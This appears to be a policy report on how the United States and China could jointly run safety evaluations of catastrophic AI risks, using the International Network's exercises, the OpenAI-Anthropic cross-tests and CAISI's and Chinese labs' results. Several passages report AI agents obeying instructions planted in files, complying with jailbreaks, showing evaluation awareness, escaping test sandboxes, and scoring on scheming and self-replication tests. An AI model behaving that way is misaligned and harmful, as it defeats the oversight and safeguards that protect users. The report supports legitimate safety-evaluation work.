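# Joint US-China safety evaluations of catastrophic AI risks through government and track-two channels

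## What a joint safety evaluation is, and who would run one

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Developers test their own models this way, and governments began to join them in late 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. In a joint safety evaluation, testers from two countries would examine a model by a method both accept. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, separately test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Their governments agreed in 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI, which could take up joint testing. Researchers from the two countries, including some who design safety tests, have also met unofficially for years.

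The evaluations concern catastrophic risks, meaning dangers of mass harm. A model might coach someone without training through making a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws to carry out a major cyberattack. Or it might escape its operators' control and pursue a course that nobody intended and nobody can stop. The two countries list slightly different risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, tests models for the American government. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but leaves out loss of control. China's national cybersecurity standards committee covered loss of control as well as cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse in its September 2025 framework, according to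 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Misuse is on both lists, so it is safer common ground for a joint evaluation than loss of control.

The United States and China have a shared interest in testing AI models together because a weapon that a terrorist builds with a model's help can kill in either country, wherever the model came from, and neither government wants that kind of help to reach third parties. Models also cross borders. Yaqi Li points out in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that a faulty system from San Francisco endangers users in Shanghai, and the reverse. Readers in each country also have reason to suspect a competitor's motive when the other country's officials find fault with their models, so a result that testers from both countries produced is harder to dismiss. Andrew Yao, a Turing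 Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a version of this argument in July 2026, when he called for open methods and reproducible evaluations as a way to build trust; the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records his remarks. However, shared evidence helps only if somebody with the power to act on it does so, and a good test of weapons knowledge may itself contain some of that knowledge.

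### The parts of an evaluation

As a harmless example, suppose a bakers' guild fears that an AI model could enable someone who has never baked to win its sourdough competition. The *threat scenario* is a description of that fear that specifies who the person is (a beginner), what he has (a home kitchen and the model) and what he achieves (a prize-winning loaf). If the guild were worried about professionals baking faster, it would need a different test.

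The guild can't practically watch a thousand beginners bake, so its testers write *tasks* that stand in for baking, such as 200 questions on why a loaf came out dense or how long to prove dough in a cold kitchen. They keep the questions private because a model trained on them would score higher than it should. It is harder to ensure that the scores predict how well a model helps people bake. A model can answer questions about dough chemistry correctly and still be no use to a beginner whose technique is wrong. Testers call this a problem of external validity, meaning that test results may not carry over to the world.

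*Elicitation* means getting the model to perform as well as it can, using better prompts, tools such as web search, repeated attempts or extra training. Say the model answers 40 percent of the baking questions correctly when the testers ask plainly, and 70 percent when they add a search tool and a well-written prompt. The guild should care about the 70 percent, since a determined beginner would find the same tricks. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers can also err the other way, by tuning their prompts so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of both errors. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China.

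A *grader* then decides which answers pass. This may be a master baker, a program that checks multiple-choice answers, or another AI model working from a written marking scheme. Testers use AI graders widely because they are quick and consistent. The International Network advises checking them against human judgement on a sample of answers.

A score of 70 percent means little without a *threshold for concern*, which the guild should set before the test. It might choose the score of a second-year apprentice. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk to bear, and it is the only part of an evaluation that isn't measurement. The International Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

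Two evaluation teams could make different choices at any of these points and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a human novice scores 55 percent on a test. A team that lets the model use a search tool measures 70 percent and reports a danger, while a team that forbids the tool measures 40 percent and reports none, even though both calculated their scores correctly.

One real test with this structure is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI and published in October 2026. It is meant to measure *uplift*, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran about 30 leading models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds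 of the time. In most cases where they identified a possible harmful use, they still answered the question. These results can be used to rank the models, but they don't show how close any model brings a novice to a weapon. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

Question sets like DualChem are among the cheapest evaluations to run. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Agentic tests give the model tools and a long task to carry out. Red-teamers try to get around a model's safeguards with prompts. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and these tendencies matter most for loss of control. The International Network's guidance excludes these four methods, so its members have agreed in writing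 only on the simplest kind of test.

### Four degrees of working together

"Testing together" can mean anything from comparing notes to opening one's unreleased models to a rival.

The mildest form of joint evaluation is *method exchange*. Each side tells the other which scenarios it worries about, how it elicits a model's capabilities, and how it grades the results. The two sides don't run tests together or share models.

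In *parallel testing*, each side tests the same model separately and the two compare results. Open-weight models suit this well because their developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that make the model work), so anyone can download, run and test them without asking permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, and CAISI has assessed it. A Chinese laboratory could run its own tests on the identical files. The comparison is of little use, however, unless the two sides exchange some information about their methods. If one side reports 70 percent and the other 40, the gap could come from the search tool, the questions or the marking, and they could not tell which from the scores alone.

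*Joint testing* means that the two sides agree on one protocol, divide the work and report together. They have to settle matters that parallel testers can leave open, such as which tools the model may use and how to word the conclusion. Each side will probably also see some of the other's questions, which does no harm if the questions are about bread but might if they are about pathogens.

*Mutual access* is the most demanding arrangement. Each side lets the other test its closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or not at all. These may include models still in development. American companies already give their own government such access by voluntary agreement. Giving it to testers from a rival power would put commercial secrets at risk, and possibly military ones.

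The ordering is rough, because mutual access doesn't require a common protocol, and two governments that would never show each other a closed model could still jointly test an open-weight one.

In a *scenario exercise*, people act out their response to an imagined AI incident. For example, officials might respond to an AI agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) spreading across hospital networks in both countries. They might usefully discover that neither side knows whom to call. But the exercise tests people and procedures, and it can run without a model, so it provides no evidence about what a model can do.

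### Who does the testing

CAISI is small for its workload. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its new name, CAISSI, reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" (SI) over "artificial intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre test advanced models, but it cannot block a release. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. It formally reports to NIST's director, but two former officials told Burke that it now also answers informally to a White House office.

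NIST charges CAISI with assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries and helping to secure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", a mandate that a Chinese partner would notice. Burke reported that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely models perform. It still publishes guidance on methods, and in late November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If only findings or methods can be public, methods are the better choice for a first exchange with China.

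CAISI leads the unclassified tests, and the security agencies handle the classified ones. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Asia Society describes this as the government's only regular classified testing of advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 started a second classified process to test for cyberattack abilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, is likely to have a large say in it. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The security agencies hold much of what a serious test of weapons or cyberattack risk would need,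 but they are the least likely to share it.

China has no equivalent of CAISI. Its official counterpart to the foreign institutes is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities and research institutes launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and most of the Chinese testers relevant here. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international conversations and that it did not itself test models.

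That seems not to have changed much. In mid-2026, Asia Society's analysts still found that the network runs no tests itself, although several members do. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards, and its hosts at the Institute for AI International Governance wrote that it would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation". But the new test sets presented there came from a Tsinghua team. Doing research on evaluation is not the same as running evaluations, and an American who wants a Chinese counterpart with test results has to go to a member institution.

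Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the closest match in subject matter. It is a government-backed research institute whose main job is to support China's AI industry, but it also does productive work on safety. Guest and Elmgren's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the lab's SALAD-Bench, a test set that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the industry ministry, with more official weight and a different tradition of testing. Its platform checked model outputs for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality", according to Guest and Elmgren. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT has since widened its safety benchmark to include risks from the most advanced models.

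The publisher of that newsletter, Concordia AI, is a social enterprise in Beijing that is independent of the state. It runs its own tests through a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and *AI Safety in China* reports that it launched the platform's second version in July 2026. It also brings Chinese and foreign researchers together, and Asia Society rates it the most active intermediary between the two safety communities. Its results do not bind any government. In both countries, the organizations skilled at testing are separate from those with the power to act on the results, which causes problems for any official channel.

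### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *Track one* talks are between governments. *Track two* talks are between non-officials, such as academics, company researchers and retired diplomats. *Track 1.5* talks are unofficial but include some officials. According to China Focus, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019 with money from private foundations. CnAISDA's Shanghai workshop included science officials from foreign embassies as well as researchers, so it is closer to track 1.5.

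A government delegation can commit an agency to joint testing and ask companies to open closed models, while track-two researchers can offer their own methods, their time and any models that anyone can download. The distinction is less clear in practice, especially on the Chinese side. CAICT is part of a ministry, so an American who attends a meeting as a private scholar may meet a state employee there, and may reasonably wonder whether that person's views are personal or official.

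## How a joint test is run, step by step

The partners in a joint test choose a risk and a model, write the tasks, fix the settings, run the test, grade the answers, compare their results and publish. The International Network, to which the United States belongs and China does not, has worked through these steps in several joint exercises since November 2024. Its experience is a good guide to what an American and a Chinese team would face, even though the participants were friendly governments. (The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China Focus notes that it dropped the word "safety" in December 2025.)

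The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same nine members carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, and the network published findings in July 2025. The United States sent representatives to the network's meeting that month, according to the department, but was not among the testers.

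*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the third exercise, openly describes what went wrong. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they paid more attention to the faults in their method than to the scores. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyberattacks.

### Choosing the risk and the model

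Each partner lists the dangers it worries about and the models it can test, and the partners look for overlap. The network chose fraud because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, and leaks because personal assistants and customer-service agents handle private data. These harms are real but not catastrophic. The cyber strand came closer, since it measured whether agents could solve hacking puzzles, some at a professional level. The main danger at this step is timidity, which could lead two governments to run a flawless test of something that worries neither of them.

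For fraud and leaks, the network tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. For cyberattacks, it used two open-weight models, which let each institute work on its own computers. An open-weight model and a set of hacking puzzles would probably also be the simplest start for the United States and China. Seah and colleagues note that the network used a version of one of its two puzzle sets from the US government's CAISI, although no American testers took part.

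### Writing and translating the tasks

Few good public tests of agents existed, so the network's testers adapted what they could find. They turned questions written for chatbots into orders, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". France contributed one existing set of tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The final test had 156 tasks in each language.

Some of the tasks were plainly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport, and a safe agent would refuse them. In others the user wanted something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Other tasks were harmless requests that a careless agent could get wrong. One asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

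The agents worked with 132 simulated tools, so they could do no real damage, but the simulation was not always realistic. A fake search tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, didn't accept some search terms that work on the real site, and agents that used them failed. Some agents also showed *evaluation awareness*, recognising that they were being tested. In English this happened at least twice with one model and five times with the other. One agent complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number, but advised the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may behave differently with a real customer, and its test score wouldn't show this.

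Members of the network then translated all of the tasks and tools, about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, from English into eight languages, including Mandarin Chinese. The sentences were fairly easy to translate, but the code was not. The translators tried to follow the habits of programmers in each language, which meant changing some names in the code and leaving others in English. Sometimes they changed a name in the task but not in the tool. For example, a Mandarin task might tell the agent to pay 王伟 while the payment tool still lists him as "David Wong". The payment would fail, and this would be scored as the agent's error. Most members started from machine translation and had people review it, but they could not test every translated tool. Seah and colleagues concluded that uneven translation had made the safety results less reliable.

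The American and Chinese teams would most obviously need each other when translating the tasks, since each can check the other's translations into its own language. An honest mistake at this step could also look like bad faith. If a Chinese developer's model fails tasks that Americans translated into Mandarin, the developer will blame the translation, and may be right. A sensible precaution is to have a person complete every task with the tools, in both languages, before any model attempts it.

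### Fixing the settings and running the test

The network tried two ways of running a test. In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the main tests itself and sent the transcripts to the other members for grading. This kept conditions uniform, but the other members had to trust Singapore to run the tests properly. In the cyber strand, Britain, the European Union and Australia ran the tests separately, so they needed a detailed agreement on settings.

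The three institutes began from the same baseline. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle, access to a command line and the Python programming language, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, was 0.7. They then varied one setting at a time.

To the testers' surprise, most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. A higher temperature worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, than on Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. If this holds more widely, partners can disagree about the wording of a prompt as long as they agree on the tasks. However, the finding comes from two models that could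 solve very little of the harder set, and better prompts or tools might help a stronger model more.

Partners should agree in advance how to score repeated attempts at the same task. On about half of the Intercode puzzles (49 percent for one model and 57 percent for the other), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model solves a puzzle in three of ten attempts, testers can report its average success rate, 30 percent, or count the puzzle as a full pass because the model solved it at least once. The second method better measures the danger from a hacker who can keep trying.

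Settings that nobody thinks to mention can also differ. One of the two models chose each token from only the 64 most likely candidates, and the other had no such limit. The testers suspected that this was why temperature affected only one model. American and Chinese testers could avoid the problem by exchanging complete configuration files instead of descriptions of their setup.

An AI agent can also escape from the computers it is being tested on. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside company that tests models, had set up a test wrongly, which let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure a week earlier. The consequences could be worse in a US-China hacking test. If an agent got out of a laboratory in Shanghai and into an American company's network, the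 company would see a cyberattack from China. The partners would have to agree beforehand on how to isolate the agents and whom to call if the isolation fails.

### Grading the answers

In the fraud and leaks strand, people graded the transcripts in every language, with each institute taking one to three languages. Two AI models graded the same transcripts. The organisers kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet so they would not sway the human graders, a change participants had asked for after the second exercise.

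By the human grades, the larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average, and between 33 and 57 percent depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23 percent. These pass rates mix safety with competence, because an agent failed a task if it refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A joint test of catastrophic risk should report safety and competence separately, because an agent that tries to build a weapon and fails poses a different danger from one that refuses.

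Judged against the human grades, the AI graders were often wrong. One disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The average gap between the two tested models was 23 percentage points, so a careless choice of grader could produce an error as large as the difference the testers wanted to measure. The AI graders usually erred by being too lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, one noted that the agent had begun a harmful task, then recorded an "outright refusal".

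The testers caused some of this themselves. Their first instructions to the AI graders listed only the ways an agent could fail, so the testers had to rewrite them to define a pass as well. The French institute pointed out that the instructions also asked the AI grader to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. The institute wrote and tried a version without that question.

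Mandarin was an exception to the leniency, with both AI graders stricter than the human graders. Either the AI graders misjudged the Mandarin transcripts or the human graders for Mandarin were more forgiving than those for other languages, and finding out which would take a second group of human graders. A US-China test could face the same problem, because the obvious division of labour is for American testers to grade the English answers and Chinese testers the Mandarin ones. Any apparent difference between the languages could then come from the graders. The network partly addressed this for English by having Australia, Japan and South Korea check Singapore's grades. American and Chinese testers could similarly both grade a shared sample before either team sees the other's marks.

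The network's graders also disagreed about what counts as harm. Seah and colleagues ask, for example, whether it is always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website. Americans and Chinese would probably find this harder to settle than the network did, because the Chinese government blocks many foreign sites. Catastrophic risks are easier to agree on, because whether a recipe for nerve agent works is a question of chemistry, and both governments would want the model to withhold it.

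### Comparing the results and publishing them

With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, small differences in the scores can't be distinguished from chance. A difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. A score of 46 percent has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so two teams that report 42 and 50 percent for the same model may not disagree. Partners should work out how many tasks they need before the test, when neither knows which side the answer will favour.

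They also need to share transcripts, because scores alone can mislead. In the cyber strand, one model ran out of tokens in 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles. Doubling the limit barely improved its results, and the testers concluded that it was spending its tokens on unproductive approaches. Without that context, the 81 percent figure would suggest that the limit was too low and was hiding some of the model's capability. The other model usually stopped long before it reached the limit. A team that received only the two success rates would have missed this difference and might have misjudged how each model would do with more resources.

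The partners can start disputing again over publication. The network labelled its models A to F, which spared their developers embarrassment and kept attention on the methods. This would suit a first US-China test, especially one that includes models from both countries. But an anonymous result gives nobody a reason to fix a particular model, so the partners would still have to tell the developers and the two governments privately which model was which.

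Naming the tested models gives their developers a stake in what is published. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models. A joint team that relies on a company for access could finish its work and then be barred from releasing its most important findings. The partners should agree before they start on who can veto what. The narrowest reasonable veto would cover dangerous details and genuine secrets but not unwelcome conclusions.

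### When rival companies tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and researchers, so their tests of each other's models are in some ways a closer parallel to a US-China test than the network's exercises are. They completed one exchange in early summer 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. All six models were already public. The companies gave each other special API access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, iAfrica reports. This made the tests more informative, because a filter that blocks a request also hides how the model would have responded.

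Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings at the same time, including some that were unflattering to OpenAI. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning that none showed a strong tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

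The exercise was modest. OpenAI said the tests were not full threat models and looked only for the kinds of bad behaviour a model might be prone to. Anthropic's researchers warned that the science behind such tests was new and far from mature. Neither company learned how much its rival's models would help someone build a weapon. During a falling-out that iAfrica calls brief, Anthropic revoked access it had given OpenAI, but both teams said afterwards that they wanted to continue. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped cross-testing would become a "regular practice".

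OpenAI and Anthropic have not run a second round of tests so far, although they came close to a deal in 2026. The Information reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, that they had discussed one earlier in the year. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes the proposed agreement, which would have been legally binding. Each company would have used the other's programming interface to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in models already on sale, but not in unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

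The plan reached the contract stage, but the companies then abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests two possible reasons, liability and copying. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". Copying is a risk because a tester who can put thousands of questions to a model can use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation.

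Copying and liability are both plausible explanations, but neither company has confirmed either one. Copying is the weaker explanation, because the plan covered only models that were already on sale, and a company set on copying those could have bought access. Liability fits the timing better, since the plan fell through once the lawyers were drafting contracts. The failure didn't end cooperation between the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

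### What carries over to rival states

The network's cyber strand would be the easiest for the United States and China to replicate. It used open-weight models and puzzles from existing research benchmarks, and each institute used its own computers, so nobody had to hand over anything secret. The partners did have to rely on each other's reports, but with an open-weight model, a team that doubts a score can easily check it by rerunning a sample of the tasks. Shared baselines, shared transcripts and double grading don't require friendly relations either, and are probably more useful between parties that suspect each other.

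Singapore's role in the other strand is harder to reproduce. It produced transcripts on its own system for eight other members to grade, and it also led the analysis. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept the other in that role. A third country could take it on, and Singapore is a reasonable candidate because it hosted a 2025 AI conference that China Focus cites as proof that both sides will accept such a venue. Otherwise each side would have to run everything itself, at twice the cost.

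The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated in 2026 depended on a shared legal system. Both are American companies, so either could have sued if the other had kept its data in breach of contract. No court could enforce such a contract between an American agency and a Chinese laboratory. But Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in 2025 without needing a court, and this sanction also works between states. It suits access that one side grants in small amounts and can withdraw at any time, but it doesn't help with data the other side has already taken.

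Fear of copying would also be much stronger between the two countries than it was between the two companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies began sharing information in April 2026 to detect Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. A Chinese safety tester who sends thousands of unusual questions to a closed American model would look much like the users this effort is meant to catch, a problem that open-weight models avoid.

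The exercises offer the least guidance on the tasks themselves. The network could use mostly published tasks because they dealt with fraud, leaked passwords and hacking puzzles. American and Chinese testers could do the same for a cyber test, but the questions in a test about enhancing a virus would have to stay secret. The two companies tested what models tended to do and left out the detailed threat scenarios that a weapons test requires. None of the exercises described here was a joint test of biological or chemical weapons knowledge between parties that distrust each other, so American and Chinese testers would have to work out the rules for sharing those tasks largely from scratch.

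## What American and Chinese testers have found separately

American and Chinese testers already evaluate some of the same models, without any agreement to do so. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so CAISI can run the models on its own machines. Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models, and they access closed ones through the developers' paid programming interfaces.

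Outside tests are especially useful for Chinese models because the developers publish so little. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

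### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The testers ran them on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

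The models differed more in their safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents using R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

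CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, the set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles that the International Network also used, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

By May 2026 CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method adapted from school examinations. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The testers fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then expressed ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the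 odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task more than 90% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek may have reported benchmarks that favored its model, or the model may have seen material from the public tests in training. CAISI's eight-month figure is an average over tasks on which the gap ranges from almost nothing to very large.

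The gap was smaller for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its safeguards were better than DeepSeek's. None of the 31 public attacks the testers tried hijacked it, and it refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective public jailbreak.

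However, GLM-5.2 never refused when the testers gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Unlike the requests it refused, these tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, so a criminal could probably get help by leaving the purpose out. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much they would help an attacker. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

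The American testers worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed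 all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

### Chinese tests of Chinese and Western models

Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 18 models in July 2025: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. The tests covered seven risk areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines), and collusion between agents.

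CAISI's reports mostly compare Chinese models with American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory also judged each model against fixed thresholds, which it calls yellow lines and red lines. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, its developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it.

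No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) reached it for self-replication and for scheming. The laboratory could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling, so this first edition was least conclusive about weapons. The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five of the areas, leaving out biological and chemical weapons and collusion. It adds harder hacking scenarios and studies how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

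Concordia AI repeats its tests to follow trends. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in China and the West and tracked hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes record levels in all four areas. Over a year, the highest value of its risk index rose by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Four models did better than human experts at finding faults in biological laboratory procedures. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

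American and Chinese testers agree most clearly about safeguards. Concordia AI tried 31 jailbreak methods and found that only the Claude and GPT families, both American, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. On one biology test, only 15 percent of all the models refused more than 80 percent of harmful questions. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks in its DeepSeek evaluation. Concordia is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic and OpenAI, so its agreement makes the American finding considerably more credible. But Concordia did not find all Western models safe. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI, while the hacking, biological and chemical indices for DeepSeek's models rose early and then fell.

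### One model, two scores

Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI both ran R1-0528 on Cybench, so their results can be compared directly. The model scored 25 percent in the laboratory's test and 35.5 percent in CAISI's.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | R1-0528, through a vendor's service | R1-0528, from downloaded weights |
| Tasks | 40 Cybench puzzles | 40 Cybench puzzles |
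| Tools | Command line, Python, internet | Command line, Python, internet |
| Attempts | One run per puzzle, with up to three answers | Probably several runs, averaged |
| Limit per run | 30 messages | Probably a budget of tokens |
| Grader | Program that checks for a secret string | Program that checks for a secret string |
| Score | 25 percent | 35.5 percent |

The laboratory's score means the model solved 10 of the 40 puzzles. CAISI's score works out to 14.2 puzzles, which is almost certainly an average over several runs because it isn't a whole number. The gap is about four puzzles, and chance could account for part of it.

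The puzzles and the grading don't explain the rest. An agent solves a puzzle by finding and submitting a secret string, so grading involves no human judgement. The teams also had similar software available. The laboratory ran its agents in Inspect, a testing program that the British institute developed, and CAISI used Inspect for its 2026 evaluations.

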